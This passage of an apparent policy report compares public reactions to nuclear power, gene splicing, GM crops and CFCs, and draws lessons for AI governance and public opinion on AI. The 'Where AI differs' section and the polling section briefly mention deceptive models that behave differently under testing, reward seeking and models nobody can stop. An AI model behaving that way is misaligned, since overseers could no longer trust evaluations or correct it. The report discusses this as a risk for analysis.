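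A more recent estimate is lower. In *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) estimate that by keeping its reactors, Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and generated about 27% of its electricity from fossil fuels in 2023 instead of 47%. That is fewer than 500 deaths a year over the dozen years after Fukushima. The two death estimates differ by more than a factor of two, so neither is precise, but both imply that the phase-out killed thousands of people. Hardly any of them would have known that their illness was connected to a decision about reactors.

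### The case for caution

Chernobyl and Fukushima showed that people who feared a much worse accident than Three Mile Island were right that one could happen. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned. It lacked the kind of strong containment building that had held at Three Mile Island. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer, and the authorities relocated hundreds of thousands of people. At Fukushima, in Japan, a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems and three cores melted, even though the country was rich and had experienced engineers.

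Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths, many among old and sick people, to the Fukushima evacuation and its aftermath, and only one to radiation. Some evacuation was sensible when nobody knew how much radiation would escape, but fear of radiation can be dangerous too. Burgess (2019), in *Environmental Risk Narratives in Historical Perspective*, argues that stories of limitless nuclear harm can hurt the victims themselves.

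Death rates also leave out some reasonable objections. Used fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and the United States still has no permanent place to put it. Civilian nuclear programs can also help a country build weapons. India made its first bomb, tested in 1974, with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A nuclear war made possible by such a program could kill more people than coal does, but we have no good way to express that risk as deaths per terawatt-hour.

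Fear may also have helped keep the death rate low. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that if the American industry ever had a strong safety culture, it began with the protesters. To oppose plants such as Diablo Canyon in California, they had to learn enough engineering and law to find specific faults. If this is right, nuclear power's safety record doesn't prove that the fear was pointless, because the industry knew the public was watching. But this is a better argument for listening to opponents about particular faults than for closing reactors that already run safely.

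### Judging the reaction

Three Mile Island caused almost no physical harm, but it exposed a real danger, because badly trained operators had destroyed a reactor without understanding what was happening. Alarm in the first few days was therefore reasonable, and so was a lasting loss of trust in the people who had said such an accident was very unlikely. But people worried much more about reactors than about coal, which was out of proportion to the risks. Slovic's surveys, in which lay people ranked nuclear power as far riskier than experts did, fit this pattern.

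The reforms at the plants targeted the cause of the accident. Opposition to all new reactors was partly misdirected, because it reduced the risk of another meltdown but led to more coal being burned. Blocking reactors would have been a better policy if cheap solar power had been the alternative, but it was not available in 1979.

The training rules, the resident inspectors and INPO all remain in place, and the evidence suggests that they work. Public opposition has weakened. In Gallup's polls, Americans' support for nuclear energy rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. By 2026 several countries had also moved back toward nuclear power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, though Germany has not reopened its last three reactors, which it closed in April 2023.

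Even Three Mile Island may produce electricity again. Its undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and closed in 2019, 15 years before its license was due to expire. Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons for American closures. In 2024, as AI pushed up demand for electricity, the owner announced plans to reopen the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft.

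In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the basis of its radiation limits. Faster decisions could save lives if new reactors replace coal, but could also cause deaths if the agency meets its deadlines by checking less carefully, since overconfidence was one of the faults the Kemeny Commission found in 1979.

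## Gene splicing in the 1970s and genetically modified crops in the 1990s

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA, the molecule that carries genes, out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the product recombinant DNA, and the method became known as gene splicing. By the mid-1990s companies were using related methods to sell modified crops, such as soybeans that survive weedkiller. Both uses alarmed the public, but neither is known to have caused the illnesses people feared. American officials relaxed most of their rules on gene splicing within about six years, while the European Union (EU) took 25 years to partly loosen its 2001 law on modified crops.

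### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, received an early warning from a colleague while using DNA from a virus that can cause tumors in animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the colleague worried that the tumor genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in laboratories and that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the genes into bacteria, but he could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists who thought of viruses as chemicals and were not used to microbiologists' precautions.

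In 1973 other researchers gave *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published an open letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but they all seem to have complied.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They had little evidence. Nobody knew, for example, whether foreign genes would help laboratory bacteria survive in the wild. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recommended in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that most of the work go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

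They described four levels of risk. Minimal-risk work, such as joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature, required precautions such as wearing lab coats and not eating in the laboratory. Moderate-risk work required gloves, safety cabinets and low air pressure in the room to keep germs from drifting out. This level covered most work with DNA from warm-blooded animals, which might contain hidden viruses. High-risk work required air locks and a shower on the way out. They ruled out a few experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins, as too dangerous for the time being.

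The scientists also planned to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. For some experiments, the later federal guidelines required strains in which only about one in 100 million bacteria would survive, so if a spill released a billion, about ten would live.

Berg and colleagues wanted precautions to be strictest at the start and to change as scientists learned more. This is a sensible way to deal with a harm that has not happened yet, because no one has to know the size of the risk in advance, and a wrong guess does less damage if people can correct it later.

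### Guidelines that could change

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only scientists funded by the NIH, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily.

The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revision within six months. Molecular biologists had written them with too little help from infection experts, who knew that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to start an epidemic. The guidelines were supposed to be revised often but included no procedure for doing so. Opponents therefore fought over the procedure, and the rules barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced.

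A new version, which took effect in January 1979, fixed this. Anyone could now see a proposed change at least 30 days before an advisory committee discussed it in public, and more non-biologists joined the committee. The NIH then loosened the rules quickly. About 80% of experiments used K-12, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. The NIH lowered the precautions for many of these experiments in 1980 and exempted K-12 research altogether in 1981. Two scientists proposed making the remaining guidelines voluntary, but the committee voted 17 to 3 for a plan that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

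In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, and none passed. A law would have covered private laboratories, which did not have to follow the guidelines. But if Congress had written the 1976 precautions into law, it might have had to pass another law each time they proved too strict.

### The Cambridge review board

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a chance to question the scientists directly. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for riskier genetic experiments, and in June 1976 a local newspaper ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked the university and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot, called public hearings. He told the scientists there not to use abbreviations, or in his words to "refrain from using the alphabet", according to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical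 Risk* (1976).

Some of the fears were extravagant. Vellucci warned that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that a residents' group wrote that death from a DNA accident might be slower and more painful than death from a nuclear one. But Cambridge Day points out that Americans had recently learned about Watergate and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Residents who had just read about Tuskegee had some reason to want more than researchers' assurances. The scientists' own pause also backfired somewhat, because some people took it as an admission that the work was dangerous.

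The city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium for another three months. It also set up a review board of local residents, none of whom had done research in biology. The members included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from both sides and unanimously recommended that the research continue under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The council, including Vellucci, passed those rules 9 to 0 in February 1977.

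The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines "or any amendment thereof", so the city's rules changed along with the federal ones. But if the NIH reduced the precautions for a type of experiment, a city committee also had to approve the experiment. Laboratories had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and investigate any unusual illness among their workers. The city could fine violators $200 a day or close the laboratory.

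About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits to work in Cambridge, so the city's rules clearly did not drive the industry away. The head of its biosafety committee thinks the clear rules helped attract the companies, but he is not a neutral judge, and they may also have come to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The review board is good evidence that a frightened public can reach a moderate decision if some of its members have time to study the question. But it is only one case, and probably an easy one, because most of the available evidence favored the research.

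### Weapons, ethics and the public

Asilomar has become a model of scientific responsibility, but critics object to what it left out. The historian Susan Wright says the organizers had to exclude the most basic questions about military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting was meant to support a system of voluntary controls. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* quotes her and adds that the organizers deliberately took biological weapons off the agenda. The summary statement warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems but did not discuss them.

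The public had no say at Asilomar either, although 16 journalists attended. The essay *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects to the assumption that scientists may take research as far as they like unless it creates a technical risk, such as a danger to public health. Scientists can use a containment scale to decide how to copy a gene safely, but not to decide whether anyone should alter the genes of human embryos.

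The organizers had some excuse, because they had four days and might have agreed on nothing, not even laboratory safety, if they had tried to settle the ethics of genetic engineering. But leaving out weapons was a serious gap. In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee declined to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA to make weapons, because a treaty of 1972 already banned biological weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but was secretly running an enormous weapons program that included genetic engineering. American guidelines would not have stopped it, but governments might have worried sooner about how to enforce the treaty if the world's leading biologists had raised the subject in 1975. The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard, told The Harvard Crimson that the fear was "overblown and under blown at the same time", because people worried about accidents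 and ignored bioterrorism.

An accidental epidemic was a reasonable fear in 1974, but the danger turned out to be very small. As with Y2K, the precautions might explain why nothing happened at first, but biologists have worked with E. coli K-12 under much lighter rules since the early 1980s, and no known public health crisis has followed. The concern at Asilomar was in proportion to what scientists knew at the time, but the talk of Frankenstein was exaggerated. The rules dealt well with accidental escape, the danger most people had in mind, but poorly with deliberate misuse. Milder versions of them remain in force, and Cambridge's committee still oversees the city's laboratories.

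### Mad cows, potatoes and the European moratorium

British ministers spent years telling people that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of reporters. In March 1996 the government announced that mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people. The disease has killed about 178 people in Britain.

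Ships carrying American modified soybeans began to arrive later that year. They had nothing to do with mad cow disease, but officials were again assuring the public that a new way of producing food was safe. European law had required approval for modified crops since 1990, and the industry had hoped this would prevent opposition.

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on television that rats had grown poorly and developed weaker immune systems after eating genetically modified potatoes. The potatoes were experimental and not on sale. The institute suspended him within days and did not renew his contract, which made it easy to believe that somebody was hiding something. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work in 1999 and found it too badly flawed to support his conclusions. There were too few rats,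 and their diets differed in other ways that could have affected the results. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published some of his data anyway that October.

Newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein foods". Supermarkets promised to keep modified ingredients out of their own brands, and manufacturers changed their recipes. The EU approved no new modified crops or foods after April 1998, and in June 1999 a group of environment ministers made the halt explicit. The halt lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a type of sweet corn.

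### The PABE focus groups

Officials commonly assumed that people opposed genetically modified food because they did not understand genetics. The PABE project, funded by the European Commission, tested this and similar beliefs by holding 55 discussion groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, mostly with citizens who were not involved in the controversy. Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) report in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* that participants knew little about the science, but their concerns did not mainly depend on factual mistakes.

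Participants asked why anyone needed the crops, who would profit, who had decided to develop them, and why nobody had told the public before the food arrived. They wanted to know whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They took it for granted that scientists could not foresee everything, and they did not demand zero risk. It bothered them that officials denied being uncertain.

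Participants also drew on daily life. They knew that bees fly from field to field, so they doubted that modified crops would stay where farmers planted them. They also doubted that everyone would follow the rules, because they knew that people cut corners at work. Most of all, they talked about how governments and companies had behaved in the past. Officials often blamed mad cow disease for an unusual loss of trust, but participants saw that episode as typical of how such institutions behaved.

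Attitudes to medicine fit this explanation. *Biotechnology and the European public*, by Sakellaris, Torgersen and colleagues, reports that a survey in November 1999 found growing opposition to modified food but continued support for medical uses. Doctors were already treating diabetes with insulin from modified bacteria, and if people had simply feared the technique, they should have feared the insulin too. Medicines offer more obvious benefits, which explains part of the difference, but the PABE participants also thought that medicines were better tested and regulated.

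The study's fifty-five groups are not a representative sample, and people may give more thoughtful reasons in a two-hour discussion than the ones that affect their shopping. Some participants wanted labels so they could boycott the products, which suggests that an honest regulator would not have satisfied everyone.

Marris and colleagues also found that people gave very similar arguments in all five countries, although the public controversy was much fiercer in some than in others. Their views hardly changed between September 1998 and October 1999, even as the dispute in Britain and France intensified. A backlash therefore requires both widespread worry and organizations that can turn it into protests, boycotts or votes.

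### The 2016 review

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of about 900 studies of genetically modified crops. It found no convincing evidence that food from the crops then on sale was riskier to eat than other food. North Americans had been eating such food since the mid-1990s, while western Europeans had eaten very little because of Europe's reluctance to adopt it. The review compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, autism, food allergies and other conditions in the two regions, and found no differences that could be linked to modified crops. This comparison could miss a small effect but not a large epidemic.

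However, the reviewers found that farmers who relied heavily on one weedkiller had encouraged resistant weeds, which had become a serious problem. They also found no sign that the crops had made average American yields rise faster than before. The PABE participants were therefore reasonable to be skeptical of the slogan that modified crops could "feed the world", which they had dismissed as a marketing ploy.

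### Wrong about the food, right about the officials

People can be wrong about a hazard and still be right to distrust the institutions in charge of it. Whether a food is dangerous is a separate question from whether those institutions would tell the public if it were, but someone with good evidence that they would not can reasonably give some weight to the claim that the food is dangerous.

Suppose that 10% of new foods are dangerous and that a regulator approves 95% of the safe ones. If it also approves 80% of the dangerous ones, its approval is very weak evidence of safety, because an approved food still has an almost 9% chance of being dangerous. If it approves only 5% of the dangerous ones, that chance falls to about 0.6%. Two people who hear the same announcement can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of 15 just because they disagree about the regulator, without either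 being wrong about genetics.

This defense of the public has limits. Distrust of officials is a reason to look for other evidence, and by 2016 there was plenty, much of it from researchers outside the companies and ministries involved in the European dispute. By then, mad cow disease no longer justified believing that the food was poisonous. Campaign groups can also be wrong or self-interested, and they deserve the same suspicion as companies.

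Distrust also calls for different remedies than a poisonous product does. Marris and colleagues recommended that institutions admit past errors, explain how they had dealt with uncertainty, and punish fraud and mismanagement heavily. Banning a technique does none of these things. The distinction will matter for AI too, because polls show widespread distrust of the companies that make it.

### From the 2001 directive to the 2026 regulation

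The EU replaced its 1990 law on releasing modified organisms with a stricter directive in 2001. It required companies to assess long-term risks and keep monitoring a crop after it went on sale, and it limited each approval to ten years. Further rules in 2003 required labels on food from modified crops. These measures addressed several of the PABE participants' questions. But surveys in the 2000s still found opposition to modified crops in nearly every member country, and since 2015 governments have been able to ban farmers from growing them without showing that they are dangerous. European farmers commercially grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, though European livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soy.

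The directive's main weakness was that it regulated crops by how they were made. Breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random changes in their DNA, and the directive exempted the resulting crops. Newer gene-editing methods can make one small change at a chosen place. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with these methods had to meet the full requirements for genetically modified organisms, although some were indistinguishable from conventionally bred plants.

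The European Commission concluded in 2021 that the law did not suit these plants, and the EU adopted new rules in June 2026. *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) divides the plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding, and the regulation exempts them from the law on modified organisms. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and remain under that law, with some adjustments. Plants with genes from species they could not breed with also remain under it, including most of the crops that caused the original dispute. The regulation entered into force in July 2026, but according to the European Commission it will apply only from July 17, 2028.

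Gene-edited plants that tolerate weedkiller cannot qualify for category 1 because they can encourage resistant weeds. According to the regulation, this problem arises however breeders make the plant, yet these requirements do not apply to conventionally bred plants with the same trait. The reform also leaves out farm animals and microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

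The European fear of eating modified food was out of proportion to any harm researchers have found. A rule based on the breeding method was also a poor way to target bad crops or bad regulators. Labels and monitoring were better aimed, because they gave people a choice and some means of catching mistakes. The law has lasted, but nobody has shown that it prevented any illness. It also kept simple gene-edited plants under the full rules long after the Commission had called those rules unsuitable.

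The EU took so long partly because it needed a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member governments, while the NIH could revise its guidelines by itself. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the final vote failed to protect consumers. The critics have a point about labels, because food from category 1 plants will not need a label identifying modified ingredients. The food is probably as safe as any other, but some PABE participants wanted labels for other reasons, including to show that companies had nothing to hide.

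## Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 nobody could see or feel what spray cans did to the ozone layer, and the only evidence of harm was a calculation by two chemists. Many Americans stopped buying the cans anyway. The government then banned most of them, and every country eventually joined a treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible. Most people never understood the science, so the episode is a good test of whether the public can respond sensibly to a danger it knows about only through experts.

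### Molina and Rowland's calculation

The chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Earlier refrigerants could burn or poison people, but CFCs seemed to do neither. The chemical company DuPont sold them as Freon for refrigerators, then found they were also an ideal propellant. By 1968 sales of CFC spray cans had reached 2.3 billion a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

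The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where all this gas went. CFCs hardly react with anything and barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out of the air. In a June 1974 paper in *Nature*, they estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years. The gases would slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms.

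The stratosphere contains most of the world's ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. The chlorine gives up that atom when it meets a loose oxygen atom, and can then destroy more ozone. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to teaching notes from Columbia University.

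Molina and Rowland also warned that the damage would be delayed. CFCs take years to rise to the stratosphere, so any ozone loss would probably keep getting worse for some time after it was detected, even if everyone cut back on CFCs. A government that waited for proof would accept decades of further harm.

### The turn against aerosols

The warning soon spread beyond readers of *Nature*. In October 1974 a character in the television comedy *All in the Family* told his wife that her hairspray could destroy the ozone. Shoppers switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. In June 1975 Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon passed the first state ban. American aerosol sales had already fallen sharply by March 1978, when federal regulators announced a ban on CFCs in nearly all spray cans.

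Manufacturers called the theory unproven. A trade association paid for a British atmospheric scientist, Richard Scorer, to tour the United States and dismiss it. DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were a danger to health. The companies could fairly point out that nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. But because of the delay, much more damage would have been on its way by the time they had the proof they wanted.

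Cohen's idea of symbolization applies here too. A spray can is as easy to recognize as a Mod's anorak, but the can contained CFCs, the actual cause of the problem. Spray cans were only part of the problem, though. Manufacturers also used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and cleaning fluids, and few people boycotted refrigerators. World production of CFCs fell for several years after 1974, then began to rise again in the early 1980s as these other uses grew.

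By then the public had lost interest in the ozone layer. When pollsters asked Americans between 1983 and 1985 to name their environmental worries, ozone depletion did not make the list, according to the National Academies. Experts had also become less worried, so the public's loss of concern was consistent with the science at the time. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2% to 4%.

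### The Antarctic hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Experts had underestimated the danger, and no model had predicted such a loss. Researchers later worked out that the extreme cold over Antarctica forms clouds, and that reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into a form that destroys ozone very quickly. Molina and Rowland had included only reactions between gases, and had said in their paper that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles.

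Diplomats had kept working while the public paid little attention. Two months before the British paper appeared, governments had signed a convention that committed them to research on ozone but not to cuts in CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole when the protocol was signed. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. DuPont, which had refused earlier that month to stop making CFCs, then announced that it would.

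A 50% cut was too small, because CFCs last so long that they would have kept building up even at half the old rate. The treaty was easy to strengthen. Its members receive regular scientific assessments and can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, without asking every parliament to ratify a new agreement. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. A chronology from NOAA, the American agency for weather and oceans, lists further changes in 1995, 1997 and 1999.

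The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries more time, and from 1990 had a fund to help them pay for the change.

### The slow recovery

Antarctic levels of the chlorine and bromine that destroy ozone peaked around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 international assessment, which projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep to their current policies. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

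The ozone hole in any single year is weak evidence of the trend, because it depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). NOAA (2026) reported in November that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong winds around Antarctica kept the air cold over a wider area. The hole would have been even larger if there had been as much chlorine as in 2000, and the agency's scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

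However, the treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that companies use up in making other products, because negotiators thought that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research finding that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. At that rate, the ozone layer outside the polar regions could take about seven years longer to recover.

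Scientists can find such problems only if they keep measuring the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. But WMO has warned that the monitoring network is shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

### What people thought was happening

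Many people who worried about ozone had only a vague idea of what it was. In *Wolf!*, an editorial in an oceanography magazine, David Brooks reported that people wondered why an ozone shortage over Antarctica mattered when Los Angeles had too much. The ozone in Los Angeles was in street-level smog, where it harms the lungs and blocks almost no ultraviolet light.

The most persistent mistake is to confuse ozone loss with global warming. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* (Meira Cartea, 2016) reports that eight out of ten Spaniards think the ozone hole is the main physical cause of climate change. According to RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, meteorologists have long struggled to persuade people that extra sunshine coming through the hole is not why the planet is warming. The Open University notes that many people pick the hole from a list of possible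 causes of climate change. Media coverage does not make that claim, but newspapers rarely explain the greenhouse effect, so readers may be connecting two environmental problems they have heard about in the news.

The two problems are connected because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Someone who gave up hairspray to stop global warming would have helped a little, for the wrong reason. But they might also think that the climate is safe now that spray cans are harmless, and see no need to burn less coal. So the mistake did little harm to ozone policy but could do a lot of harm to climate policy.

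People acted sensibly without understanding the chemistry, which isn't very surprising. Dan Kahan points out in *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance* that everyone, including scientists, depends on far more science than any one person could check. Most patients who take antibiotics could not explain how the drugs work. A shopper in 1975 needed to know only that certain cans might be dangerous and that a roll-on was not. The advice was correct and easy to follow, which mattered more than whether the shopper could explain it.

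### Ungar's broken shield

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar, who also doubted that anyone can call fear of a future harm exaggerated, tried to explain why the ozone hole moved people more than climate change did. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), he assumes that most people know little science and will learn more only if something encourages them to. The ozone hole encouraged them in two ways.

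The ozone hole came with what Ungar calls "bridging metaphors", familiar images that make an unfamiliar subject easy to grasp. People already knew about protective shields from science fiction like *Star Trek*, so they could picture a shield around the Earth with a hole that let in deadly rays. The greenhouse effect has no such image, and the word "greenhouse" suggests a rather pleasant place.

The hole also produced a "hot crisis", a feeling of immediate, concrete danger in everyday life. Anybody who went out in the sun could worry about skin cancer. The atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon, quoted in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, thinks people understood that danger. In 1987 newspapers reported that the American interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty, and he was widely mocked. Climate change seemed more remote,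 and alarm about it during the hot summer of 1988 soon faded.

Ungar's explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two cases that differ in other ways. Most obviously, as The New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us* observes, giving up CFCs did not force anyone to change how they lived, whereas cutting carbon emissions might. People may find it easier to believe in a danger when the remedy requires little change. The hole also cannot explain why people turned against aerosols, because they did so a decade before it was discovered, although the ozone shield and the fear of skin cancer were already in the news. The image of a hole in the sky has also been so successful that many people now wrongly apply it to climate change.

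### Judging the response

The harm from CFCs was real. NASA scientists later simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

Concern matched the danger fairly well in the 1970s. Nobody had measured any damage, but the possible harm was large and slow to reverse, and switching deodorants cost almost nothing. In the early 1980s people worried too little, though this was understandable because experts were lowering their estimates of the danger. Some stories were also false, including reports in the early 1990s that the ozone hole was blinding sheep in southern Chile. Researchers found that the sheep had an eye infection.

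The public was reacting to the real cause of the damage, CFCs. The boycott and the 1978 ban dealt only with spray cans, and the Montreal Protocol extended the limits to refrigerators, foam and other uses. Those rules have lasted for almost forty years, and the ozone layer is recovering because of them.

Public pressure was only one reason for this success, and it affected governments unevenly. Wardle, Kerr and McElroy note that national reactions were strongest in countries with interested journalists and vocal environmental movements. It also helped that about twenty companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Substitutes for spray cans were already on sale. Replacing DuPont's other CFCs was less simple than The New Republic suggests when it says the company had easy replacements close at hand. DuPont had cut back its research around 1980, when new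 rules looked unlikely, and said in 1986 that replacements would take about five years. The prospect of regulation gave it a reason to finish the work.

### Where AI differs

Like the CFC industry, frontier AI (the most advanced models at any given time) has few producers. A handful of companies train these models, using specialized chips that very few firms can make. But a finished model is easy to copy, and some developers let anyone download theirs. Although a government can inspect a chemical plant, it cannot recall a model once thousands of people have saved it.

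A roll-on deodorant does nearly everything a spray does, but frontier AI has no obvious substitute. Companies and governments want the abilities that weaker systems lack, and much of the danger comes from those same abilities. DuPont could also expect to make money from replacements for CFCs, whereas it is hard to see what an AI company would sell instead of more capable models.

The damage from AI is also harder to measure than ozone loss. Researchers can test for particular failure modes, such as reward seeking, but they can't measure how close the world is to a loss of control the way scientists can measure the thickness of the ozone layer. A deceptive model might also behave differently while being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring ozone.

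Governments could copy the Montreal Protocol's design for AI, with modest limits at first, regular scientific reviews and a quick way to tighten the rules. The *International AI Safety Report* already does part of the reviewing, but there are no worldwide limits for it to inform. Starting with weak limits would be riskier for AI than it was for ozone in 1987. Countries had time to correct the protocol because ozone thins over decades and can recover, but they might have no chance to correct anything after losing control of AI.

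## What the public fears about AI, compared with researchers

Americans who gave up spray cans in the 1970s feared the same chemicals as the scientists who had raised the alarm. The public's fears about AI match researchers' fears less closely. Poll respondents tend to worry most about hacking, false information and lost jobs, while alignment researchers worry about models that deceive their testers or that nobody can stop. The size of the gap depends on how pollsters ask their questions and which researchers we compare with the public.

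### How worried Americans are

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52% of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was making AI familiar, and the share has hardly changed since.

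Concern has shifted toward younger adults, though. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56% to 47%.

The wording of a poll greatly affects how many people give a positive answer about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected Americans. When pollsters offer a middle answer, as Pew and Gallup do, only 9% of people choose the positive one. When Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October 2026 whether AI was good or bad for society, 42% said good and 57% said bad. An AI company could accurately quote the 42% and a campaigner the 9%, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

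People are less negative about AI's effect on them personally than about its effect on society. In the Ipsos poll, 50% thought AI was good for them personally and 49% thought it was bad, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the difference is much larger on some questions than on others. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

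### Other countries

Most of the good polling is American, and the United States may be unusually hostile to AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cites Stanford University data showing that the share of people worldwide who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

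In Britain, 28% of people told the Office for National Statistics in 2023 that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, while 57% thought the benefits were greater or the two were balanced (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). These figures do not show a worldwide backlash, but they are older than the American ones, and opinion may have soured since.

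### How the question changes the ranking

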